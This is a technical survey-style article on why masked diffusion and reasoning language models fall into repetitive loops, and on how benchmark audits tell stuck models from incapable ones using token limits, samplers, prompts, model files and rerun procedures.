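The network gives every blank its own probabilities, which don't specify which words belong together. Suppose a model has to fill two blanks in "She painted … … door", and its training supports three completions:

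| Completion | Probability |
|---|---|
| the big | 45% |
| near the | 30% |
| by the | 25% |

In "She painted ___ ___ door", "the" is the most probable word for both blanks, at 45% for the first and 55% for the second. A sampler that fills both with their top choices writes "She painted the the door", which never appears in the training text. Drawing each word independently from its probabilities would produce the same error about 25% of the time. Filling one blank at a time avoids the error, because once the second blank holds "the", the network predicts "near" or "by" for the first.

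Ren, Zhan and colleagues (2026) give an arithmetic example in *Edit-Based Refinement for Parallel Masked Diffusion Language Models*. If the training data contains "2 + 2 = 4", "2 + 3 = 5" and "3 + 2 = 5", choosing the most probable number at each position separately gives "2 + 2 = 5".

More training can't remove this error. Zhong, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Parallelism and Generation Order in Masked Diffusion Language Models*, give a lower limit on the KL divergence from the true distribution to one that chooses each word separately. For two words, it is

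C = H(first word) + H(second word) − H(both words together)

where H is entropy. In the door example, C is 0.69 even though every individual probability is exactly right. C is zero when neither word depends on the other, which includes cases where the context already determines both. A model can therefore safely fill in much of the punctuation and formatting of a data record in parallel.

### Fast filling as a cause or a symptom

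Zhong and colleagues also compared repetitive and normal outputs from LLaDA2-flash, a model with 100 billion parameters. They counted how many positions the model filled per step and measured the filling order with Kendall's τ, which is the share of position pairs filled left to right minus the share filled right to left. A τ of 1 means strict left-to-right writing. In repetitive outputs, the model filled five to seven times as many positions per step as in normal ones, and τ was close to zero. In normal outputs on mathematics, reasoning and programming tasks, τ was above 0.8.

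Filling many positions at once accounts for part of the low τ. Two positions filled in the same step count toward neither direction, so a block filled in a single step has a τ of exactly zero.

The researchers attribute the pattern to "entropy collapse", in which the model puts nearly all its probability on one token for each blank, so the sampler fills many blanks at once. Fast filling would then be a symptom of repetition. This is plausible, especially since correct answers were also filled faster than incorrect ones, which suggests that fast filling isn't harmful in itself. But the repetition could also have started because the sampler filled too many blanks together. To test which explanation is right, researchers have to hold the number of blanks filled per step constant.

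Yang and Pan (2026), in *GRAFT*, report such a test on LLaDA-8B, a smaller model from the same line. It continued 100 short openings from human-written text for 512 tokens, filling one blank per step. It worked through the text in blocks of 64 tokens, and the researchers varied the order within each block:

| Order within a block | Temperature | 4-gram repetition |
|---|---|---|
| Most confident first | 0 | 80.9% |
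| Most confident first | 0.5 | 77.6% |
| Most confident first | 1 | 63.8% |
| Random | 1 | 0.0% |

Severe repetition therefore doesn't require parallel filling. Yang and Pan blame it on filling the blank the model is most confident about first, which they call "semi-greedy". Even at temperature 1, the sampler draws a candidate for every blank but keeps only the one with the highest probability, so it rarely keeps unlikely words. Random order removes this preference. However, text filled in random order also used 3.6 times as many different words per 100,000 as text filled in confidence order at the same temperature, so some of it may have been incoherent, which a repetition score wouldn't detect.

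More steps can even increase repetition in ELF, a different kind of diffusion language model that refines vectors and turns them into words only at the end. When Yang and Pan raised the number of steps from 16 to 32, 4-gram repetition rose from 0.6% to 2.8%. Perplexity, as measured by GPT-2, improved from 44.5 to 24.2, so a developer who checked only perplexity would have thought the text had got better.

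### Falling back on common words

Masked models usually repeat themselves more when they generate text in fewer steps. Hong and colleagues had a model describe 100 photographs in 64 tokens each, using between 4 and 32 steps. With fewer steps, variety dropped sharply and more tokens repeated the one before. They also gave the model a single mask with no text or image. Its top predictions were a newline, "the", a comma, a space and a full stop, and these tokens made up more than 95% of the repetition in the captions.

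Researchers have proposed that the mask itself biases the model. Every blank starts as the same token, so the model starts with the same built-in preference for common tokens at each one. The surrounding text and the image have to outweigh this preference, and with few steps the model has little filled-in text to use. The researchers call the pull towards these shared predictions mask prior drift.

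To measure the drift, they estimated the direction in the network's hidden states that represents the shared preference. They did this by averaging the vectors for the whole vocabulary and passing the result through the network. The cosine similarity between this direction and the average state of the blanks during generation was 0.88, where 1 means the same direction. But when they compared different numbers of steps, the similarities were much lower and rose only from 0.255 with 32 steps to 0.283 with 4. Such a small increase seems unlikely to explain the sharp rise in repetition by itself.

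Common words can also dominate the predictions without any bias from the mask. Sun, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Why Mask Diffusion Does Not Work*, point out that a model has to predict a blank far from any known word by averaging over everything that might come in between. For example, the previous blank might be equally likely to hold any of four nouns, each followed by its own typical verb 40% of the time and by "and" 20% of the time. Averaged over the nouns, each verb has a probability of 10% and "and" still has 20%, so "and" becomes the top prediction although it isn't the most likely word after any of the four nouns. For this reason, several distant blanks in a row can have the same top prediction.

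Sun and colleagues also derive how quickly certainty fades with distance. They assume that the two most likely next words always have probabilities ω₁ and ω₂ when all earlier words are known, and that different preceding words have different favourites. If the top probability at one blank is M, the top probability at the next is at most

(ω₁ − ω₂) × M + ω₂

With ω₁ = 0.6 and ω₂ = 0.2, this limit falls from 60% at the first blank to 44% at the second and 38% at the third, and levels off at 33%. The assumption that each word has a different most likely next word is strong, since many words are most often followed by the same function word. Still, a LLaDA model showed a similar early decline, with its average top probability over 400 questions falling steeply across the first 15 blanks. It rose again near the end of the row, where the model predicted that the text would be over. In one example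 where the model predicted all 128 positions at once, the output began with loosely related words, followed by about 70 commas in a row.

Both explanations predict the same repeated words, so the 95% figure doesn't show which is right. A well-trained model should predict common tokens for a mask without context, whether or not the mask also distorts its predictions later. Hong and colleagues found that their direction was nearly the same as one weighted by word frequency, with a similarity of 0.90. A better test would compare the model's predictions for distant blanks with the true word frequencies at those positions.

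Both explanations apply mainly when the sampler has to fill blanks the model is uncertain about. With enough steps, a sampler that starts with the blanks the model is most confident about can leave distant ones until their neighbours are known. So neither explanation accounts well for the repetition in LLaDA-8B, which filled one blank at a time, or in LLaDA2-flash, if it was as certain of its tokens as the researchers believe.

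### When the model uses outdated context

A model can also repeat words while filling one blank at a time if it uses outdated information about the neighbouring words. An autoregressive model can store its intermediate results for earlier tokens because later tokens never change them. In most diffusion language models, each newly filled blank changes these results for all positions. Recomputing them all at each step is slow, so developers often reuse results that are a few steps old.

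Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Context Tokens are Anchors*, first reported that this shortcut makes models repeat tokens. In a follow-up, *CoTA++* (2026), they had three models describe 500 photographs. Without the shortcut, at most 4.6% of the descriptions contained the same token twice in a row. With it, up to 99.6% did, and one 512-token description contained a run of 465 identical tokens.

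The researchers then varied how often LLaDA-V updated its results for the response. When it updated them at every step, 0.6% of 128-token descriptions contained a doubled token. When it updated the whole response only every seventh step, and a quarter of its positions in between, 96.8% did. Reserving four of the in-between updates for the blanks about to be filled lowered this to 4.4% without increasing the number of updates. This is strong evidence that outdated results at those blanks cause most of the repetition.

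This is probably the same error as in the door example. If the model computed its results for a blank before the neighbouring blank was filled, it chooses the word as though the neighbour were still blank, much as if it were filling both in the same step.

Counts of doubled tokens miss repeated phrases. Without reuse, LLaDA-V doubled a token in only 2.4% of its 512-token descriptions, but 24.6% of its 4-grams repeated earlier ones. The low rate of doubled tokens therefore doesn't contradict the heavy repetition that Yang and Pan found in LLaDA-8B.

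Zhao and colleagues also found that the network was unusually uncertain about repeated tokens in its later layers, but this uncertainty disappeared in the last two. A model can therefore give a repeated token a high final probability even though most of its layers were uncertain about it, so the finding need not conflict with the entropy collapse in LLaDA2-flash.

### Comparison with autoregressive loops

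A diffusion model can write "the the" in a single step, before the text contains any copy to reinforce, so self-reinforcement, which keeps autoregressive loops going, can't fully explain repetition in these models. A diffusion model can also repeat a word to the left of an existing copy. Sun and colleagues note that an end-of-text token in the last position makes another more likely in the position before it, so the text can fill with end tokens from right to left.

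Self-reinforcement may still keep long loops going. LLaDA2-flash writes one block after another, and its repetitive outputs fill the 32,000-token window, so later blocks follow many earlier copies. Xu and colleagues measured how the probability of a span changes with each copy in autoregressive models, but none of these studies did so for diffusion models. Researchers could do this by giving a diffusion model texts with increasing numbers of copies, each ending in a blank block.

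### Which remedies carry over

Repetition penalties work less well when a sampler fills several blanks at once, because tokens chosen in the same step don't affect each other's penalties. To catch repeats within a step, the sampler would also have to compare the new tokens with each other. Raising the temperature helps only partly. It reduced LLaDA-8B's repetition from 81% to 64% when the sampler filled the most confident blanks first.

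Researchers can also edit hidden states, as they do in autoregressive models. Hong and colleagues developed Mask Prior Suppression, which weakens the part of each blank's final hidden state that points in the shared direction. The reduction is larger for blanks more closely aligned with that direction, up to 10% in LLaDA-V and 30% in LaViDa, another model that describes images. On DetailCaps, a test of detailed image descriptions, this raised LaViDa's score from 8.3 to 56.1 but LLaDA-V's only from 59.8 to 60.0. The full method, which also helps the model attend to distant parts of the image, reduced LaViDa's repetition at every number of steps tested.

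It is less clear that the gains come from suppressing the shared direction in particular. On a test of describing marked objects, LaViDa scored 39.5 with only the attention change and 44.0 with suppression added, whether the researchers suppressed the shared direction or a random one. They reported no random control for DetailCaps, where the gain was largest. The random directions may also have contained some of the same bias. In a separate comparison, a random direction had a similarity of 0.43 to the average state of the blanks, whereas unrelated directions in 4,096 dimensions normally have a similarity near zero.

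Generating text in an order closer to left to right addresses the problem of words chosen separately more directly, but it loses some of the speed. Sun and colleagues recommend finishing blocks of only 4 or 8 tokens before moving on. Zhong and colleagues found that the diffusion models closest in accuracy to autoregressive ones already use small blocks. One of them uses blocks of four tokens and fills in one token per step, which makes it almost autoregressive. *Reliable Parallel Decoding in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) proposes a more selective rule, which delays a token until the earlier tokens it depends on have settled. For example, the model should fill in the total of a bill only after all the amounts are filled in.

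A model can also correct its text after filling every blank. Ren and colleagues trained a LLaDA model to do this by replacing, deleting or inserting tokens. With an eighth of the usual number of steps, this raised accuracy by 33.6 points on GSM8K's school mathematics problems and by 11.6 points on HumanEval's programming tasks. The model can delete a doubled word, but these scores don't measure how much repetition the edits removed.

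## Benchmark audits: when a stuck model is scored as an incapable one

In a typical benchmark, a program sends the model a question and limits its response to a fixed number of tokens. The program then searches the response for a final answer, often with a simple text pattern, and compares it with an answer key. If the model loops until it reaches the token limit, the program finds no answer and scores the response zero, the same as a wrong answer.

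An answer can be missing for reasons other than a loop. The output limit may be too short for a sound response, the prompt may mislead the model, or the scoring program may fail to detect an answer that is there. To find the cause, auditors keep the model the same and change one part of the test at a time.

### Limits that are too short

Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, changed only the token limit. Qwen3-8B answered the 1,319 school mathematics problems of GSM8K with greedy decoding, and the weights, prompts and scoring rule stayed the same throughout:

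| Token limit | Responses cut off | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100% | 0.08% |
| 128 | 99.1% | 4.85% |
| 256 | 59.2% | 51.55% |
| 512 | 3.0% | 92.04% |
| 1,024 | 0.2% | 93.18% |

Doubling the limit from 256 to 512 tokens raised accuracy by 40 points. At 1,024 tokens, only two or three of the 1,319 responses were still cut off. An endless loop would have filled the longer limits too, so nearly all the responses cut off at 256 tokens must have been long rather than looping.

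Some responses gave the correct answer before the token limit cut them off. With a limit of 256 tokens, 40.8% of responses finished, but 51.55% were correct. Even if every finished response was correct, almost 11 percentage points came from responses that were cut off.

Reasoning models need a much higher token limit because they write the reasoning trace before the answer. When Verma switched on Qwen3-8B's reasoning and kept the limit at 256 tokens, every response ran out of tokens, the average answer length was zero, and accuracy was 8.4%. Smaller Qwen models may not finish their reasoning even with a higher limit. The one in Farid's test kept returning to the same step in new words. A longer limit would distinguish slow but sound reasoning from reasoning that never finishes, whereas a loop detector would class both as normal.

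Missing answers can also make a model look better than it is. Jo (2026), in *Committed Before Reasoning*, asked Qwen3-8B whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there, but the model usually recommends walking. With reasoning on and a limit of 1,024 tokens, it gave the wrong answer in 45% to 95% of responses, depending on the system prompt. Without reasoning the range was 85% to 100%, so reasoning seemed to help.

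Jo then read the 35 responses that contained no recommendation and found that the limit had cut off 31 of them in the middle of the trace. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, no response was cut off, and the share of wrong answers rose to between 85% and 100%. The apparent benefit of reasoning almost disappeared. Because Jo had measured the share of wrong answers, each missing answer had counted in the model's favour. A test that measured right answers would have counted it against the model.

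### Samplers, prompts and software

Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks with ten models. On the 500 multiple-choice questions in one of them, CyberMetric, the 8-billion-parameter security model Primus-Merged scored 17.2% with greedy decoding and 57.2% with sampling (temperature 1, top-p 0.9, top-k 50). CyberMetric's paper specifies the sampling settings, but its published code defaults to greedy decoding.

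Switching from greedy decoding to sampling changed whether the model's answer was correct on 274 questions. The net gain was 200, so 237 answers must have become correct and 37 incorrect. The greedy score was low because the model often continued the text of the instructions instead of naming an answer, not because it looped. Most other models were much less sensitive to the setting, and the scores of eight of the ten changed by 3 points or less.

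The same benchmark did make another model loop. The benchmark's prompt asks for answers in the form "ANSWER: X", and a 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model often repeated that placeholder until it reached the token limit. The model scored 4.0%, while the median for unaffected models was 91.9%. Sampling raised the score only to 4.8%, but removing the placeholder from the prompt restored valid answers. A tester who changed only the sampling method might have concluded that Gemma didn't know the material.

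Berriche and colleagues also found failures in which the benchmark's settings prevented the model from answering. RedSage-Bench stops the output at the first line break, and Qwen3.6 writes one in its reasoning, before it answers. The model scored 0.0% under that rule and 85.9% once it could finish. SecEval limits each answer to five tokens, which is below the minimum accepted by the service that hosts GPT-5.4, so every request failed. GPT-5.4 still scored 0.3%, because the scoring program read letters in the error messages as answers. With a limit of 16 tokens, it scored 81.4%.

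Scores also depend on the rule used to extract the final answer. Verma applied three such rules to the same set of GSM8K outputs, and accuracy ranged from 54.59% to 90.37%. The software that runs the model can have a similar effect. Verma cites a 2026 study by Pape and colleagues in which one reasoning model's GSM8K score varied by 16.6 points across five such programs, with the same weights, prompts and decoding settings.

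Developers sometimes evaluate models with settings that make loops more likely. In *Mellum 2 Technical Report*, Kojic, Bondyrev and colleagues (2026) compared their coding model with several others using greedy decoding throughout, the setting under which reasoning models loop most. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the reasoning version of OLMo-3-7B scored 29.3% and the ordinary version 40.9%. The scores for Ministral-3-14B were 46.0% and 58.6%. Loops could explain part of these gaps, but the score tables don't include the truncation or loop rates needed to check. Two Qwen3.5 models did at least as well with reasoning as without, so reasoning versions don't always score lower under greedy decoding.

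### Faulty model files

Sometimes a tester downloads a broken version of a model. Patodiya (*Broken on Arrival*, 2026) tested 305 files, nearly all of them quantized, from the official library of Ollama, a popular program for running models on one's own computer. Seven files, all low-bit versions of models with at most 4 billion parameters, solved at most 6 of the 164 programming tasks in HumanEval+.

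Patodiya rebuilt five of them from the original weights with the same method and obtained identical weights, so the files weren't corrupted. The failure came from the method, which rounded the weights without calibration, a step that runs sample text through the model to find which rounding errors matter most. With calibration, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B solved between 76 and 113 tasks, up from 0, at three of the four compression levels where it had failed. An earlier study had measured 0% for a 2-bit version of this model on another programming test and attributed the score to low precision. Patodiya's result suggests that the missing calibration may have been the cause, although it is unclear whether that study used the same file.

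The seven broken files failed in different ways. A 2-bit version wrote unrelated words and then repeated "program" until the token limit. A 3-bit version began a function, described what it should do, and stopped without writing any code. Flagging files that hit the limit in at least 20% of outputs would have caught only three of the seven, so a low truncation rate doesn't prove that a model works.

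Two other files, versions of a DeepSeek coding model on the Hugging Face platform, lacked the template that marks where the user's message ends. Between 87% and 96% of their outputs ran to the token limit, and in a smaller test nearly all outputs continued with made-up turns of the conversation. With the right template and the same model weights, the number of tasks solved rose from 16 to 98 for the first file and from 18 to 101 for the second.

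### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

The best-known argument over whether failing models are stuck or incapable concerns four puzzles. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, a paper from Apple, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) asked reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 to list every move of a solution, and checked the moves with a simulator. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves N disks one at a time from one peg to another without placing a larger disk on a smaller one, which takes at least 2^N − 1 moves. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents must cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless the actor's own agent is also there.

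Accuracy fell to almost zero once the puzzles passed a certain size. Near that point, the models also began to write shorter reasoning traces, even though most stayed well below a limit of up to 64,000 tokens. Shojaee and colleagues interpreted this as a fundamental limit on how well the models' reasoning scales.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by Claude Opus, argued that the experiment had measured limits on output. At about 10 tokens per move, the solution for 12 disks takes 41,000 tokens and the one for 13 takes 82,000, which exceeds the output limit. Some River Crossing puzzles, those with six or more pairs and a boat for three, also had no solution, so a model scored zero whatever it wrote. Lawsen then asked several models for a short program that prints the moves for 15 disks instead of the moves themselves. They did very well,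 though there were too few trials for a reliable estimate.

The first version of the reply made a stronger claim, based on the assumption that models rewrite the whole list of moves at each step of their reasoning, so that the token count grows with the square of the number of moves. Under that assumption, the output would exceed 64,000 tokens at 7 disks, close to where accuracy collapsed. Readers objected that for large puzzles the models go straight to the final list. Lawsen corrected the calculation and acknowledged that most models collapsed before 9 disks, well short of the token limit. A full solution for 8 disks needs only about 2,550 tokens.

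The corrected reply therefore argues that models chose to stop early. It quotes an output in which a model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". Stopping early could explain some incomplete lists, but not wrong moves. In their revised paper, Shojaee and colleagues report that the first error in the 8-disk puzzle typically came at around move 40 of 255. If these errors are illegal moves rather than points where a list ended, the models were making mistakes long before length became a problem.

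Errors accumulating at a constant rate over a long list of moves don't explain the results either. With one error in every 40 moves, a model would complete 255 moves about 0.2% of the time, which matches the collapse. But it would also fail more than half of the 5-disk puzzles, which take 31 moves, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved almost all of those. Errors must therefore have been more frequent in the larger puzzles.

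Shojaee and colleagues also ran DeepSeek-R1 at temperature 0 to test whether random sampling had caused the slips. The collapse still occurred, and came slightly earlier. In the 8-disk puzzle, the model failed at temperature 0 but succeeded in 18.2% of attempts with sampling. Loops may have contributed to that difference, since they are most common at temperature 0. The revised paper leaves out the Tower of Hanoi with more than 12 disks and River Crossing with six or more pairs, but keeps its conclusion. Its best remaining evidence is River Crossing with three pairs, where most of the models couldn't find an 11-move solution, which is too short for output limits to matter.

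The two sides partly measured different abilities. Writing a program shows that a model knows the recursive solution to the Tower of Hanoi, which is in many textbooks, while listing the moves tests whether it can carry that solution out. Shojaee and colleagues found that models did no better when the prompt included the method, so the difficulty seems to be in carrying it out. The collapse was mostly a real failure at the task they set, but for the Tower of Hanoi it isn't evidence that the models didn't understand the puzzle.

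These models are now old, and their results are weak evidence about current ones. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (Islam, Ameen and Hamid, 2026) tested 16 open models on chains of up to 128 rules of the form "if A then B", and most made almost no errors. This is only partial evidence about how newer models handle long deductions, because the chains require no planning and the right answer was always "True", so a model could score perfectly without following them.

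### Agents that repeat an action

Agents, which act through software tools over many steps, can get stuck repeating actions as well as text. An agent might run a command, get an error message, and run the same command again until it reaches the step limit. A detector that checks each message for repeated text would miss this, because no single message contains any repetition. To catch the loop, a detector has to compare actions and their results across steps. A repeated action isn't always a fault, since an agent may have good reason to check every minute whether a long job has finished.

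METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, calls a bottleneck spurious if modest changes to the agent's tools, prompts or training would remove it, and real if it reflects a lack of ability. The same loop can be either. Suppose an agent clicks a "Submit" button 40 times and nothing happens. If the text description of the page given to the agent doesn't show that the button is disabled, a better description would fix the problem, so the bottleneck is spurious. If the page shows that the postcode is missing and the agent never fills it in, the bottleneck may be real.

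A stuck agent and an incapable one both score zero, so only the log of the agent's actions can distinguish them. Changing the procedure can end a loop, as it did for the AI system working on research mathematics, but the agent may still not find an approach that works.

Developers can also build part of the distinction into their software. When Kojic and colleagues trained Mellum 2 with reinforcement learning, their system retried an answer check if the checking service was temporarily unavailable, and gave a zero only if the response itself couldn't be scored. It also excluded overlong responses from training, so that the model wouldn't learn from attempts that had merely been cut off.

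### When the failure is real

Loops don't explain every low score. Ending a loop doesn't supply a missing fact or method, and the edited Gemma 4 models looped less but also finished less often.

A high truncation rate can also matter less than it seems. Garg and Sagtani (2026), in *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing*, tested four Gemma 4 models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, with a 256-token limit that cut off 65% of the responses. But the scoring program failed to find an answer letter in only 5.4% of the largest model's responses and 12.4% of the smallest's, so most of the cut-off responses must already have contained one.

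Among the responses with an answer letter, the largest model got 82.1% right and the smallest 53.2%. Counting the other responses as wrong lowers these scores to 77.7% and 46.6%. Even if every response without a letter from the smallest model had been right, it would have scored 59.0%, far below the largest. Missing letters therefore can't explain the gap, though some models might have changed their answers with room to finish.

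Truncation probably did more harm when a language model graded the responses. The largest model scored only 58.3% on MMLU under this grading, perhaps partly because the grader marked down unfinished explanations. Garg and Sagtani recommend length limits that cut off fewer than 5% of responses. They also conclude that such problems inflate the share of questions that no model can answer, but their figures don't show this consistently. On medical questions, the grader often accepted fluent but wrong answers. It marked all four models wrong on 3.0% of the questions, while the largest model chose the wrong letter on 16.7%.

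Patodiya's tests show persistent failure more clearly. The five broken files that were rebuilt still solved none of 15 easy tasks when Patodiya raised the token limit from 768 to 2,048, or sampled at temperature 0.2 with three different seeds. A stuck model would probably have succeeded at least once. These files had lost the original models' ability to write working code.

Islam and colleagues excluded all cut-off responses from their accuracy scores, so truncation can't explain the large failures they found. When the premises contradicted each other, the models were supposed to answer "Indeterminate". Models without reasoning training scored close to zero, and reasoning models did better but remained unreliable. The scoring may be partly or wholly responsible, because the prompt never told the models to answer "Indeterminate" for contradictory premises. In classical logic anything follows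 from a contradiction, so "True" is also defensible.

Excluding missing answers can also hide a failure. On a task from CTI-Bench, another security benchmark, Gemma 4 gave a readable answer to only 2 of 1,000 questions. Some of its other outputs repeated a single number. Both readable answers were correct, and the official scoring ignores the rest, so Gemma scored 100%. Counting the rest as wrong would give 0.2%. When Berriche and colleagues ran the task again with standardised prompts and scoring, Gemma scored 70.9%, far from both figures.

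### A test procedure

The best way to tell a stuck model from an incapable one is to rerun the test under different conditions. Suppose a reasoning model attempts 200 problems at temperature 0.6 with a limit of 4,096 tokens. It gets 104 right and 36 wrong and doesn't answer the other 60, so it scores 52%.

The tester should first read some of the 60 outputs to rule out a missing template, a stray stop rule or an answer that the scoring program missed. If none of these problems turns up, the tester can report how many outputs reached the token limit and how many looped. Here all 60 reached the limit, a truncation rate of 30%, and a detector finds verbatim loops in 24 of them, a loop rate of 12%. The model's score without a limit could be anywhere from 52% to 82%, depending on how many of the 60 it could have solved.

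Next, the tester raises the limit to 16,384 tokens for the 60 unfinished problems. Of the 36 outputs without a loop, 30 now finish, and 21 of these are right. The other 6 and the 24 looping outputs run to the new limit, so 30 problems still have no answer. The score is now 62.5%, including the 21 problems that the model solved once it had more tokens.

The tester then reruns the 30 stuck problems with a new random seed, as Jha did with the pruned model. This requires sampling, since greedy decoding would return the same loops. Of the 30 new runs, 12 are right, 3 are wrong and 15 get stuck again. Because a second attempt also corrects some ordinary mistakes by chance, the tester reruns the 45 problems with wrong answers for comparison. This gives 9 right answers, or 20%, compared with 40% for the stuck problems. The gap suggests that some loops had stopped the model from solving problems it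 could solve, though with so few problems the difference could still be chance.

A change of sampler has to cover all 200 problems, because a setting that prevents loops may spoil other answers, as repetition penalties can. At temperature 1 and the longer limit, the model gets stuck on only 12 problems. The table shows all four results:

| Test | Right | Wrong | No answer | Score, all problems | Score, answered problems only |
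|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 tokens | 104 | 36 | 60 | 52.0% | 74.3% |
| 16,384 tokens | 125 | 45 | 30 | 62.5% | 73.5% |
| 16,384 tokens, stuck runs redrawn once | 137 | 48 | 15 | 68.5% | 74.1% |
| 16,384 tokens, temperature 1 | 128 | 60 | 12 | 64.0% | 68.1% |

Compared with the second row, the higher temperature removed more than half of the stuck runs but added only three right answers. On balance, it replaced stuck runs with wrong answers. The improvement would have looked much greater from the loop rate alone.

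Pruned models often state the right answer and carry on, so the tester can also search the traces of the 15 runs that got stuck twice. Only the last answer the model presented as final should count. If 4 of the 15 are right by this rule, the score would be 70.5%. The tester should report this figure separately, because a user would never have received those four answers.

The report should include both the score for all problems, which shows what a user gets, and the score for answered problems, which shows how often the model is right when it finishes. The second score probably overstates the model's ability, as it may have for the pruned models.

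Any model used for comparison needs the same longer limit and redraw. Suppose a second model scores 80% on these problems and never gets stuck. Its lead shrinks from 28 points under the original limit to 11.5 points after the longer limit and the redraw, so more than half of the apparent gap in ability came from runs that hadn't finished. Unfinished runs don't explain the first model's 48 wrong answers, because in those runs it had enough room and still got the problem wrong.
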